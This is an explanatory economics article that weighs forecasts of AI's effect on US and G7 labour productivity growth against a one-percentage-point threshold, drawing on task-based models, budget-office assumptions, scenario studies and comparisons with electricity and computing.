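# Will AI raise annual productivity growth by more than one percentage point?

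## What one extra percentage point means, and what official forecasters assume

Labour productivity is an economy's inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Over long periods, its growth largely determines how fast average incomes can rise. In the United States, productivity grew by roughly 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about twice as fast during the information-technology boom that began in the mid-1990s. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists' estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to that rate have differed more than tenfold. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had forecast 1.5 points in 2023, and some heads of AI companies expect far more.

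One percentage point a year is a natural place to divide this range. An extra point would raise US productivity growth most of the way from its 2010s pace to that of the IT boom, but would be ordinary by the standards of people who expect AI to transform the economy.

The question is how much faster output per hour grows with AI than it would have grown without it, averaged over about ten years. A few years of 2.5% growth would not be enough to show a large AI effect if something else caused them, and AI could have added a full point to a decade of 1.5% growth if growth would otherwise have fallen to 0.5%. Nobody can observe growth without AI, so every estimate depends partly on a guess about it, and that guess can change the answer. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts American productivity growth at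 about 1.5% a year for 1987–1995, 1.3% for 2013–2019 and 2.4% since 2022. A forecast of 2.5% is therefore 1.2 points above the 2013–2019 pace, which would pass the one-point threshold, but only 0.1 points above the pace since 2022.

### From total factor productivity to output per hour

Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour (productivity). A country with a shrinking workforce can therefore have fast productivity growth but slow GDP growth, so a GDP forecast can be misleading evidence about AI.

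The research organisation RAND splits growth in output per hour into three additive parts: improvements in the quality of labour, such as better training; capital deepening, meaning more equipment, software or buildings per hour worked; and total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that the other two do not explain. If an insurer buys servers and its staff handle more claims as a result, part of the gain is capital deepening. If the same staff find a better way to handle claims with the same equipment, the gain is TFP.

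Many estimates of AI's effect are estimates of TFP, and a reader who compares them directly with a threshold for labour productivity will understate them. The standard textbook model shows by how much. Write output as $Y = A K^{\alpha} H^{1-\alpha}$, where $K$ is capital, $H$ is hours, $A$ is TFP and $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of income. Holding the quality of labour fixed, growth in output per hour is then

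$$g_{Y/H} = g_A + \alpha \, g_{K/H}.$$

A rise in TFP makes machines and buildings more profitable, so firms invest until capital per hour grows at the same rate as output per hour. The equation then simplifies to $g_{Y/H} = g_A/(1-\alpha)$. With a labour share of 0.6, a TFP gain of 0.6 points a year is enough to add one point to annual labour productivity growth. With a labour share of 0.5, a gain of 0.5 points is enough.

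Capital takes years to adjust, so over a decade the figure may well lie between the TFP gain and the converted one. It could also be higher for a while if firms build data centres well before the efficiency gains they hope for. The conversion resolves only a small part of the dispute, because Acemoglu's figure is still far below one point after dividing by 0.6.

### A higher level or a faster growth rate

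Suppose output per hour starts at 100. After ten years of growth at 1.5% a year it reaches 116, and after ten years at 2.5% it reaches 128, about 10% higher. So one extra percentage point of annual growth for a decade is equivalent to raising the level of output per hour by about 10% at the end of that decade. A forecast that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher in ten years implies only about 0.15 points of extra growth a year.

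After the decade, growth might fall back to 1.5%. The economy would then stay 10% more productive than it would have been without the extra growth, which economists call a level effect. Growth might instead continue at 2.5%, and the gap would reach 22% after twenty years and keep widening. This is a growth effect. A tool that speeds up a fixed set of jobs produces a level effect, because it stops adding to growth once everyone who can benefit from it has it. A growth effect requires continuing improvement, for instance from AI that keeps getting better or that speeds up invention.

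AI could meet the threshold of one extra point a year over ten years without permanently raising the growth rate, but the gains would have to come quickly. A one-time productivity gain of 10% would be enough if it arrived within a decade. Spread over thirty years, the same gain would add about a third of a point a year and miss the threshold, even though productivity would end up at the same level.

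### Assumptions in public budgets

Governments have to assume an answer because a budget projection needs a growth rate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that prepares projections for Congress, first put an explicit AI adjustment into its baseline in February 2026, according to CSIS. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) gives the adjustment as 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, and the think tank Third Way specifies that this is TFP growth. Bove (2026) reports the same assumption as output being 1% higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI. Dividing the 0.1 points by labour's share of income gives about 0.17 points of annual labour productivity growth, a sixth of the one-point threshold. In its own summary, CBO (2026) projects faster productivity growth from generative AI while an ageing labour force grows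 slowly, with GDP growth averaging 1.8% a year from 2027.

That figure may soon rise. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a conference in October that the agency had detected an increase in TFP (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He said the forecasts due in early 2027 would incorporate the agency's views on AI and show stronger growth, but he gave no number.

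The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a fuller calculation in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025). Arnon estimates that generative AI could affect 40% of GDP, that firms will find it worth automating 23% of that, and that they will save about a quarter of the labour cost on the tasks involved. Over two decades, Arnon expects the share worth automating to grow from just under 10% of GDP to around 15%, and the savings to reach 40%. Multiplying 15% by 40% and by a labour share of about 0.6 gives 3.6%, close to the 3.7% by which Arnon projects AI will have raised TFP in 2075. The projected gain by 2035 is only 1.5%. AI's contribution to annual growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 points in 2032, then declines as firms run out of new uses for the tools. It remains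 permanently positive, at less than 0.04 points, because the sectors that use AI most also grow faster and become a larger share of the economy.

This is almost entirely a level effect. Even in the peak year, the gain converted to labour productivity is a third of a percentage point. But Arnon acknowledges that the calculation leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation, which are most of the ways a larger effect could arise.

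The White House is far more optimistic, though it is hard to say how much of its forecast depends on AI. American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics* describes the assumptions in the 2026 Economic Report of the President, which the Council of Economic Advisers prepares. The report assumes GDP growth of 3% a year for ten years, almost all of it from productivity growth of 2.9%, with practically no growth in the labour force. Productivity grew 1.8% a year over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), so the administration assumes an acceleration of 1.1 points from all causes together. AI would have to account for nearly all of that to pass the threshold. The Council's better-known AI figure is from January 2026, when, as Bove reports, it credited AI-related investment with 1.3% of GDP growth in the previous year. That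 figure measures spending on data centres and chips, which counts as output when they are built, whether or not they ever make workers more productive.

By CBO's rule of thumb, which CSIS cites, a sustained change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. Scaled up, a full extra point would reduce deficits by around $3 trillion. Arnon's very preliminary estimate that AI could cut deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035 fits the rule well.

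Even so, one extra point might not stabilise the debt. Ma reports Swagel's rough estimate that real GDP would have to grow by 5–6% a year to hold debt steady relative to GDP. The Penn Wharton model's estimate is 3.5–4%, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said 3% would be enough. Adding one point to CBO's 1.8% gives 2.8%, which is below all three. An older CBO scenario is much more optimistic. According to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), productivity growth half a point faster would keep debt at 113% of GDP, compared with 156% by 2055 in the baseline. But that baseline predates the 2025 tax cuts, and debt in the scenario still rises well above its starting point of 100% before levelling off.

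If AI also puts people out of work, not all of the gain reaches the treasury. A team at Yale modelled productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years. Without that surge, government debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035. Axios reports that with the surge and a shrinking labour force, debt reaches 108% if displaced workers get help on the scale of unemployment benefits, and 112% if they get something closer to a pension.

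### The argument over interest rates

Central banks face the same uncertainty over a shorter horizon. A central bank tries to keep spending in line with what the economy can supply at stable prices. If AI lets firms produce more from the same hours, supply grows, pressure on prices eases and the bank can set lower interest rates. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does Productivity Affect Inflation, Jobs and Pay?* (2026) discusses this link between generative AI and lower inflation. Kevin Warsh adopted this argument for lower rates when he was the nominee for chair of the Federal Reserve, a post he has since taken up. When CBO published its estimate of a 0.1-point boost in February, Lawder and Cowan (2026) of Reuters observed that so small a boost removed a key support for the case for lower rates.

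Even a large productivity boost need not lower interest rates. Firms that expect AI to pay off borrow now to build data centres, and households that expect higher incomes save less. Both push rates up. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that rates will stay above their average of the past decade, partly because federal debt is larger and productivity grows faster. Warsh's argument works best if AI raises supply before it raises spending.

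So far, spending on AI seems to have come before the productivity gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, find that data-centre investment has climbed sharply and inputs such as memory chips have become more expensive, but that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity. They don't speak for the Board. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that cutting rates in the hope of an AI miracle was too optimistic. Ma reports that by October investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, and long-term yields were at their highest in 24 years, partly because AI companies were borrowing heavily.

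Someone can be sceptical about rate cuts and still expect AI to have a large effect. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, told Feng that the data-centre boom is pushing prices up. He also expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, an increase almost exactly at the one-point threshold, though he did not attribute all of it to AI. He dismissed the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

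### A survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters

Single forecasts like these may not represent wider opinion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about the American economy to five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and members of the public. Each person gave an overall forecast, then forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

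The median respondent in every group expects GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. That is 0.5 points above the typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private firms (2.0%) and 0.8 points above the typical long-run forecast (1.7%). These figures are for GDP rather than output per hour, but adjusting for that would probably change the gap only slightly, because respondents expect labour force participation to decline only about as much as the ageing of the population would suggest, and CBO's baseline already includes such a decline. The gap also includes the effect of anything besides AI that respondents think is missing from the forecasts.

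These forecasts are modest even though the average economist in the survey gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. The scenarios describe what AI systems will be able to do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. Economists who explained why they stayed close to the historical trend cited similar obstacles, including slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, an ageing population, and the long time that earlier technologies took to show up in growth.

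If AI progresses rapidly, experts forecast GDP growth of around 4% a year (economists alone say 3.5%), or 1.5 to 2.3 points above the baselines. They also expect labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop. With fewer people producing more, output per hour would rise by more than the GDP figures show. Most experts therefore think that AI of this kind would add more than one percentage point to annual productivity growth. A median forecast of less than one extra point is still compatible with a sizeable chance of more than one, since someone who gives rapid progress a probability of one in five can offer 2.5% as a best guess.

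Karger and colleagues divided the variation in experts' long-run forecasts into a part due to different expectations about AI progress and a larger part due to different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Economists' overall forecasts are close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario vary widely, so faster AI progress would raise the typical forecast without bringing the forecasters into agreement.

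## Estimates built up from tasks

Most published forecasts, including Arnon's for the Penn Wharton model, use what economists call a task-based model. Forecasters divide all paid work into tasks, estimate which ones AI will do or speed up, and add up the savings. Because the calculation is nearly the same in each forecast, the disagreement between them can be traced to particular numbers.

The adding up relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. A small efficiency gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the gain times that part's share of the economy. Suppose processing invoices accounts for 1% of all costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before with 0.2% fewer resources. Applied to AI over ten years, this becomes

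$$\text{TFP gain} = E \times P \times S \times L.$$

$E$ is the share of the economy's tasks that are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or substantially speed them up, whether or not anyone uses it yet. $P$ is the share of exposed tasks where using AI will be profitable, and $S$ is the average saving in labour cost on those tasks. $L$ is labour's share of the cost of the work, included because AI saves people's time but not the cost of buildings and equipment.

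### One formula, two answers

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu multiplies 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5% to get a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The figure of 0.71% that still circulates comes from a draft whose abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% and get 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

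The largest part of this tenfold gap comes from exposure, which Aghion and Bunel put at three times Acemoglu's figure. Their profitable share is 2.2 times his, and their cost saving is 1.5 times his. The labour shares hardly differ.

Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who went through the tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations, and rated whether a language model could make each one significantly faster. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks. Aghion and Bunel then assume that roughly the same share of GDP is exposed. That seems generous, because a job that depends on reading and reasoning can rate as highly exposed even if half the working day goes on something else. Another task-by-task study that they cite found only 18.5% for advanced countries. Acemoglu's 20% may be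 too low, however, because Eloundou and colleagues were rating what the language models of 2023 could do.

Both estimates base the profitable share on the same study. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that using AI would save American firms money on only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could in principle handle. Acemoglu uses that number unchanged. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming the cost of AI won't fall for a decade. They use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the profitable share to about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80%. Their objection looks right, though the 23% and 50% figures are both for computer vision, not language models.

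The cost savings are averages from workplace experiments. Acemoglu averages a 40% gain for professional writing tasks with a 14% gain for customer-service agents. Aghion and Bunel add a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the programming task was narrowly defined. For customer-service agents, they use the 25% gain reached after a few months. Treating a productivity gain as an equal cut in cost slightly overstates the savings, because an agent who handles 25% more chats an hour costs only 20% less per chat.

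Both results are for TFP. Converting them to labour productivity means dividing by labour's share of income, which roughly cancels the $L$ in the formula. So once firms have had time to invest, output per hour rises by about $E \times P \times S$. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give a gain of 12% over the decade, or 1.2 points a year, which passes the threshold. Acemoglu's give 1.2% over the decade, or about 0.12 points a year. The three inputs must multiply to about 10% to add one point a year for ten years.

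Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is not far above one percentage point. It would fall to exactly one point if exposure were 50% instead of 60%, and below one point if firms took much longer than ten years to install the extra capital. They give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points of annual TFP growth, depending on which studies one believes. Correcting a single input would not raise Acemoglu's estimate to the threshold, however. With 60% exposure and his other inputs unchanged, output per hour rises by only 3.7% over the decade.

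Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. The early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for smaller savings on these hard tasks brings the TFP gain below 0.53%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for the GDP gain as 1.1–1.6% over ten years, which is higher because firms invest in response to AI. Even the top of that range is only 0.16 percentage points a year.

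### Where the formula can mislead

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is exact only for very small changes. If AI makes a task much cheaper, the task's share of spending also changes. When firms need all their tasks done and cannot substitute one for another, that share falls and further improvements to the task add less to overall productivity, a pattern known as the Baumol effect.

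Treating spending shares as fixed, as Hulten's theorem does, makes little difference at the scale of most forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which spending shares change and tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Under three sets of assumptions about AI up to 2030, the model gives TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. Multiplying the same inputs together, as Hulten's theorem suggests, gives 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4%. Acemoglu's estimate differs from Aghion and Bunel's by a factor of ten, so the approximation cannot be the main reason they disagree.

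The formula's omissions could matter more. It covers only savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster research. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this limitation in their own estimate. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials, though they note that the materials must still be tested in a laboratory. They also say their estimate could be too high, because a few large firms control most of the data and computing power and may keep out competitors who would have put AI to new uses.

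Korinek and colleagues do include research, and find that by 2030 research adds well under 1% to labour productivity, even if AI advances extremely fast. Physical work such as running experiments slows research, and new ideas take years to accumulate and raise output, while the estimate covers only four years. They think this is probably a lower bound because their model omits some ways better AI could speed up AI development.

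The inputs to these estimates are also old. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its newest model scored 41.3%. The exposure ratings, profitability study and experiments used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel all predate the 2.5% score. With today's models, all three inputs would probably be higher, and Acemoglu's would rise more because he made no allowance for improvement.

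Scaling up the forecasts in proportion would be a mistake, though. Freelance projects come with a written brief, the necessary files and a clear end point, unlike most work inside a company. A client whose AI agent succeeds 41% of the time also has to check every result and find another way to do most of the projects. Organisations take time to change, too. According to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% if larger firms count for more. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were making noticeable use of AI for 14% of all tasks, and that AI was involved about one in ten times that somebody performed one of those tasks, which works out to about 1.4% of all work.

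### What the institutional forecasts assume

The best-known high estimate comes from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, who forecast in 2023 that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. They assume that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies. Acemoglu's comparable figure is 4.6% (20% times 23%), which explains a large part of the difference between the two estimates. Briggs and Kodnani also count what people produce with the time that automation frees up.

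The 1.5 points apply to a ten-year period of widespread adoption, which need not begin right away. Briggs and Kodnani added far less when they turned their estimate into a GDP forecast. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reported that they added 0.1 points to American growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. One reason was the time adoption takes. The electric motor and the personal computer began to show up in productivity data only after about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. The other two reasons were that Goldman's existing forecasts already included some technological progress and that underlying productivity growth had been slowing. Both make the 0.4 points hard to compare with the one-point threshold. If growth would have slowed without AI, then AI contributes more to growth than it adds to the forecast.

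Goldman's estimate has hardly moved since. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Briggs and Sarah Dong still expected AI to automate 25% of work hours and raise labour productivity by 15%. In a later Goldman Sachs interview, Briggs repeated that productivity would rise 15% after full adoption, and said that AI was not yet having a big impact on the broader economy. A 15% gain would add 1.4 points a year if it took ten years, which is above the one-point threshold, but only 0.9 points a year if it took fifteen. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the bank's forecast that AI will begin to displace more workers only in the years after 2027, which suggests that the bank does not expect a sudden start.

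Jim Covello, then Goldman's head of global equity research, disagreed. In the bank's *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (2024), Covello argued that AI would have to solve complex problems to justify its enormous cost, and that it was not built to do so. Covello said that earlier technologies such as the internet were cheaper from the start than what they replaced, whereas AI often replaced low-wage work with an expensive system. Covello also doubted that costs would fall fast enough, because Nvidia faced so little competition in AI chips. In the formula, these arguments imply a low $P$. The argument about complex problems has held up poorly, but the one about cost is harder to dismiss while spending keeps growing. Fortune (2026) reported in March that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to make $667 billion of capital investments in 2026, 62% more than the year before.

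McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) contains two estimates that people often confuse. Generative AI alone would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040, so even the top of the range is below one point. Generative AI combined with all other automation technology, including robots, would add 0.5 to 3.4 points. A McKinsey figure of three points a year is therefore mostly a forecast about other technologies. McKinsey's more recent work has concentrated on jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI, other automation and broader economic trends may require roughly 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) to change jobs over the next decade.

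For the other rich countries, the most useful estimates come from four economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, apply Acemoglu's method to each industry separately. They assume a 30% gain on exposed tasks and replace the profitable share with a forecast of adoption. A firm counts as an adopter only if it uses AI in its core business, not if its staff occasionally draft emails with a chatbot. AI spreads at the pace of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one.

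In the slow scenario, where AI also gets no better than the language models of 2023, it adds 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth, depending on the country. The medium scenario gives 0.5 to 1 point and the fast one 0.8 to 1.3. The United States and Britain are at the high end because finance, software and professional services make up about a quarter of their economies, compared with around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. In the fast scenario, where AI spreads at the speed of mobile phones, it would add more than one point in the United States but not in Italy or Japan.

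The International Monetary Fund is more cautious about estimating AI's economic effect. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that AI, lower tariffs and lower uncertainty could together raise global output by about 1% in the near term, according to Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025). That one-time gain has three causes and implies little about growth over a decade. In its July 2026 update, the Fund credited AI mainly with an investment boom that was offsetting some of the damage from war in the Middle East, according to Asoodani's *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (2026).

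| Estimate | Measure | Horizon | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | ten years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | ten years | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | ten years of widespread adoption | 1.5 |
| McKinsey, generative AI alone | labour productivity | to 2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
| McKinsey, all automation | labour productivity | to 2040 | 0.5–3.4 |
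| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | labour productivity | ten years | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, Italy and Japan | labour productivity | ten years | 0.2–0.8 |

### Three scenarios for 2030

All of these forecasts predate the large jump in AI capabilities during 2026. Korinek and colleagues published a newer one in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, although the views are their own. They start from measurements of AI use in mid-2026, partly from Anthropic's data on its model Claude, and ask what the American economy would look like at the start of 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change.

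| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
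| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each assumption in the extreme scenario is at most about three and a half times its modest counterpart, but these differences multiply, so the GDP gain is twenty times as large. Averaged over the six years from 2024, AI adds about 0.3 points a year to GDP growth in the modest scenario, 1.4 in the substantial one and 4.9 in the extreme one. The one-point threshold therefore lies between the modest and substantial scenarios. In the substantial scenario, AI delivers most of the required 10% gain by 2030. Because fewer people have jobs, output per worker rises slightly more than GDP in the substantial scenario and much more in the extreme one.

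The scenarios also show that dividing TFP by the labour share can understate the effect of AI on output. In the substantial scenario, that rule would predict a GDP gain of about 5% from the 3.1% TFP gain, but GDP rises by 8.3%. The rule assumes that labour's share of income stays the same. When AI takes over tasks completely, firms need many more machines to do the work people used to do, and the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. The size of the GDP gain depends on how easily the economy can supply chips, data centres and power. If capital is much harder to expand than Korinek and colleagues assume, the gain shrinks to 6.4%.

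Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. In the model, the median respondent's answers imply that GDP would be 8.6% higher by 2030, very close to the substantial scenario. But the answers of a quarter of respondents imply a gain of 3% or less, and those of another quarter imply 19% or more. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

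Current data cannot distinguish between the three scenarios, because they start from the same point and hardly differ before 2028. The small effects of AI on the job market so far are what one would expect both if AI turns out to be a modest technology and in the first year or two of the extreme scenario.

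## Evidence from past technologies and growth theory

Task-based forecasts count savings on work that people already do, but the largest gains from earlier technologies often came from reorganising that work. Many economists therefore compare AI with general-purpose technologies. These are the few inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Carollo and colleagues say that AI appears to have all three features.

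### Electricity and computers

American factories began adopting the modern form of alternating current around 1890, yet at least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919. Early adopters mostly replaced their old power source with an electric one and kept the central shaft that drove every machine in the building. The large gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line practical.

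Computers took nearly as long. Their share of business equipment levelled off only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) compares the two periods. In both, American labour productivity grew slowly for about 25 years and then sped up for a decade. The faster growth lasted from 1915 to 1924 in the first period and from 1995 to 2004 in the second.

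Aghion and Bunel, whose task-based estimate was 0.68 points a year, also used this history to make a forecast. They subtracted growth before each boom from growth during it and assumed that AI would raise growth by as much.

| Labour productivity growth, % a year | Before | During | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8 (1899–1913) | 3.1 (1921–1932) | 1.4 (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
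| Information technology, United States | 1.4 (1984–1995) | 2.2 (1996–2007) | 1.0 (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

A repeat of electricity's productivity gains would pass the one-point threshold and a repeat of the IT boom's would fall just short, but both results depend heavily on the choice of years and data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American productivity growth at 2.8% a year for 1995–2004, which is 1.3 points above the 1.5% that CSIS gives for 1987–1995 and would put the IT boom over the threshold. The electricity result is just as sensitive, because the European boom years of 1921–1932 overlap with a slowdown in the United States from 1924 to 1932.

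The timing is even less certain. Aghion and Bunel assume a lag of thirty years and count from the 1990s, when machine learning began to replace hand-written rules, so they expect the gains within a few years. Counting from the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 would put the gains in the early 2040s. They also expect the acceleration to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

### Software as a stand-in for AI

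One reason to expect a shorter lag is that the industry producing AI is already large. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2025) uses steam to show how much size matters. Between 1760 and 1800, productivity in making steam engines improved by about 3% a year, but steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to overall productivity growth because the industry was a tiny part of the economy. Between 1830 and 1860, it added 0.29 points a year. Software producers already account for about 6% of American business output.

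Their model divides the economy into a sector that creates knowledge, such as software, designs and research, and a sector that uses it. AI makes the knowledge sector more productive, and the cheaper knowledge then leads everyone else to invest in more of it. In the long run, the addition to labour productivity growth is

$$\left(\omega + \frac{s}{\ell}\right)\Delta,$$

where $\omega$ is the knowledge sector's share of output, $s$ is the share of income that goes to owners of its assets, $\ell$ is labour's share, and $\Delta$ is how much faster TFP grows in the knowledge sector than elsewhere. Suppose $\omega$ and $s$ are both 10% and labour's share is 60%. TFP in the knowledge sector would then have to grow 3.75 points a year faster than in the rest of the economy to add one point overall. American software industries have recently managed TFP growth of 5.6% a year, but marketing, design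 and the rest of research would have to improve quickly too.

Bontadini and colleagues' central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Europe has a smaller software industry, but it has lagged the United States more in the growth of that industry's productivity and of firms' software capital.

Bontadini and colleagues also argue that the effect has already begun. Software contributed 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0% annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the increase from the 2012–2017 growth rate. This is good evidence about software but much weaker evidence about AI, since most of the period came before ChatGPT and plenty of business software does not use machine learning. They acknowledge that tying the acceleration to advances in AI would take further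 research. If AI is already providing part of the extra percentage point, their estimate could be right without growth rising by a full point from its current rate.

### What a handful of cases can prove

Economists picked the three cases of steam, electricity and computing because they succeeded. A fair comparison would also include other technologies that looked as promising at the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter, and supersonic passenger flight, which airlines abandoned.

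Recent productivity growth doesn't help much in predicting future growth either. In American data since 1948, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that one point of faster growth in one decade predicts less than 0.1 points of faster growth in the next, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slow 2010s are therefore little evidence against a boom, but they also don't suggest that one is due.

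Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, draws a much more pessimistic lesson from the history. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarise his argument, though they disagree with it, in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*. Electricity, indoor plumbing and air conditioning could each be invented only once, and each raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Computers did the same on a smaller scale, and after 2004 American productivity growth fell by more than half, to 1.3% a year. On this view, AI is one more layer of computing and will prompt fewer further inventions than electricity did. Research in fields from computer chips to crops and drugs also produces less progress per researcher than it used to, which suggests that good ideas may be getting harder to find.

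Gordon is probably right that the IT boom was a one-time gain, but an AI boom of the same size would still add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Gordon can conclude that AI will add far less than one point only if it is the last stage of the computer revolution rather than a new one. The history of electricity is some evidence against that, because American productivity growth slowed in the late 1920s but rose again to 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940, though recovery from the Depression may explain part of the rise. Gordon was also writing before AI systems could do original mathematics, and if AI can produce new ideas, it differs from earlier computing in the way that matters most to the argument.

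### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics could also miss the early gains. Suppose an insurer's staff work 1,000 hours a week and settle 1,000 claims. To reorganise around AI, they spend 100 of those hours each week for a year cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and learning the new system. They settle only 900 claims a week, so measured output per hour falls by 10%. But the 100 hours have created an asset, much as building a new office would. If that asset is worth as much as the 100 missing claims, true productivity has not fallen.

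The next year all 1,000 hours go back to claims, and with the new system the staff settle 1,050. Measured productivity jumps by 17%, from 0.9 to 1.05 claims an hour, although the true gain is 5%. This dip and rebound is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out for the whole economy. For TFP, the error in measured growth is

$$g_{\text{measured}} - g_{\text{true}} = \frac{rK_u}{Y}\,g_{K_u} - \frac{zI_u}{Y}\,g_{I_u}.$$

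Here $K_u$ is the stock of unrecorded assets, $I_u$ is new investment in them, $r$ and $z$ are their respective prices, and each $g$ is a growth rate. Early on, unrecorded investment grows quickly while the stock is small, so official growth is too low. Later the stock is large and investment levels off, so official growth is too high.

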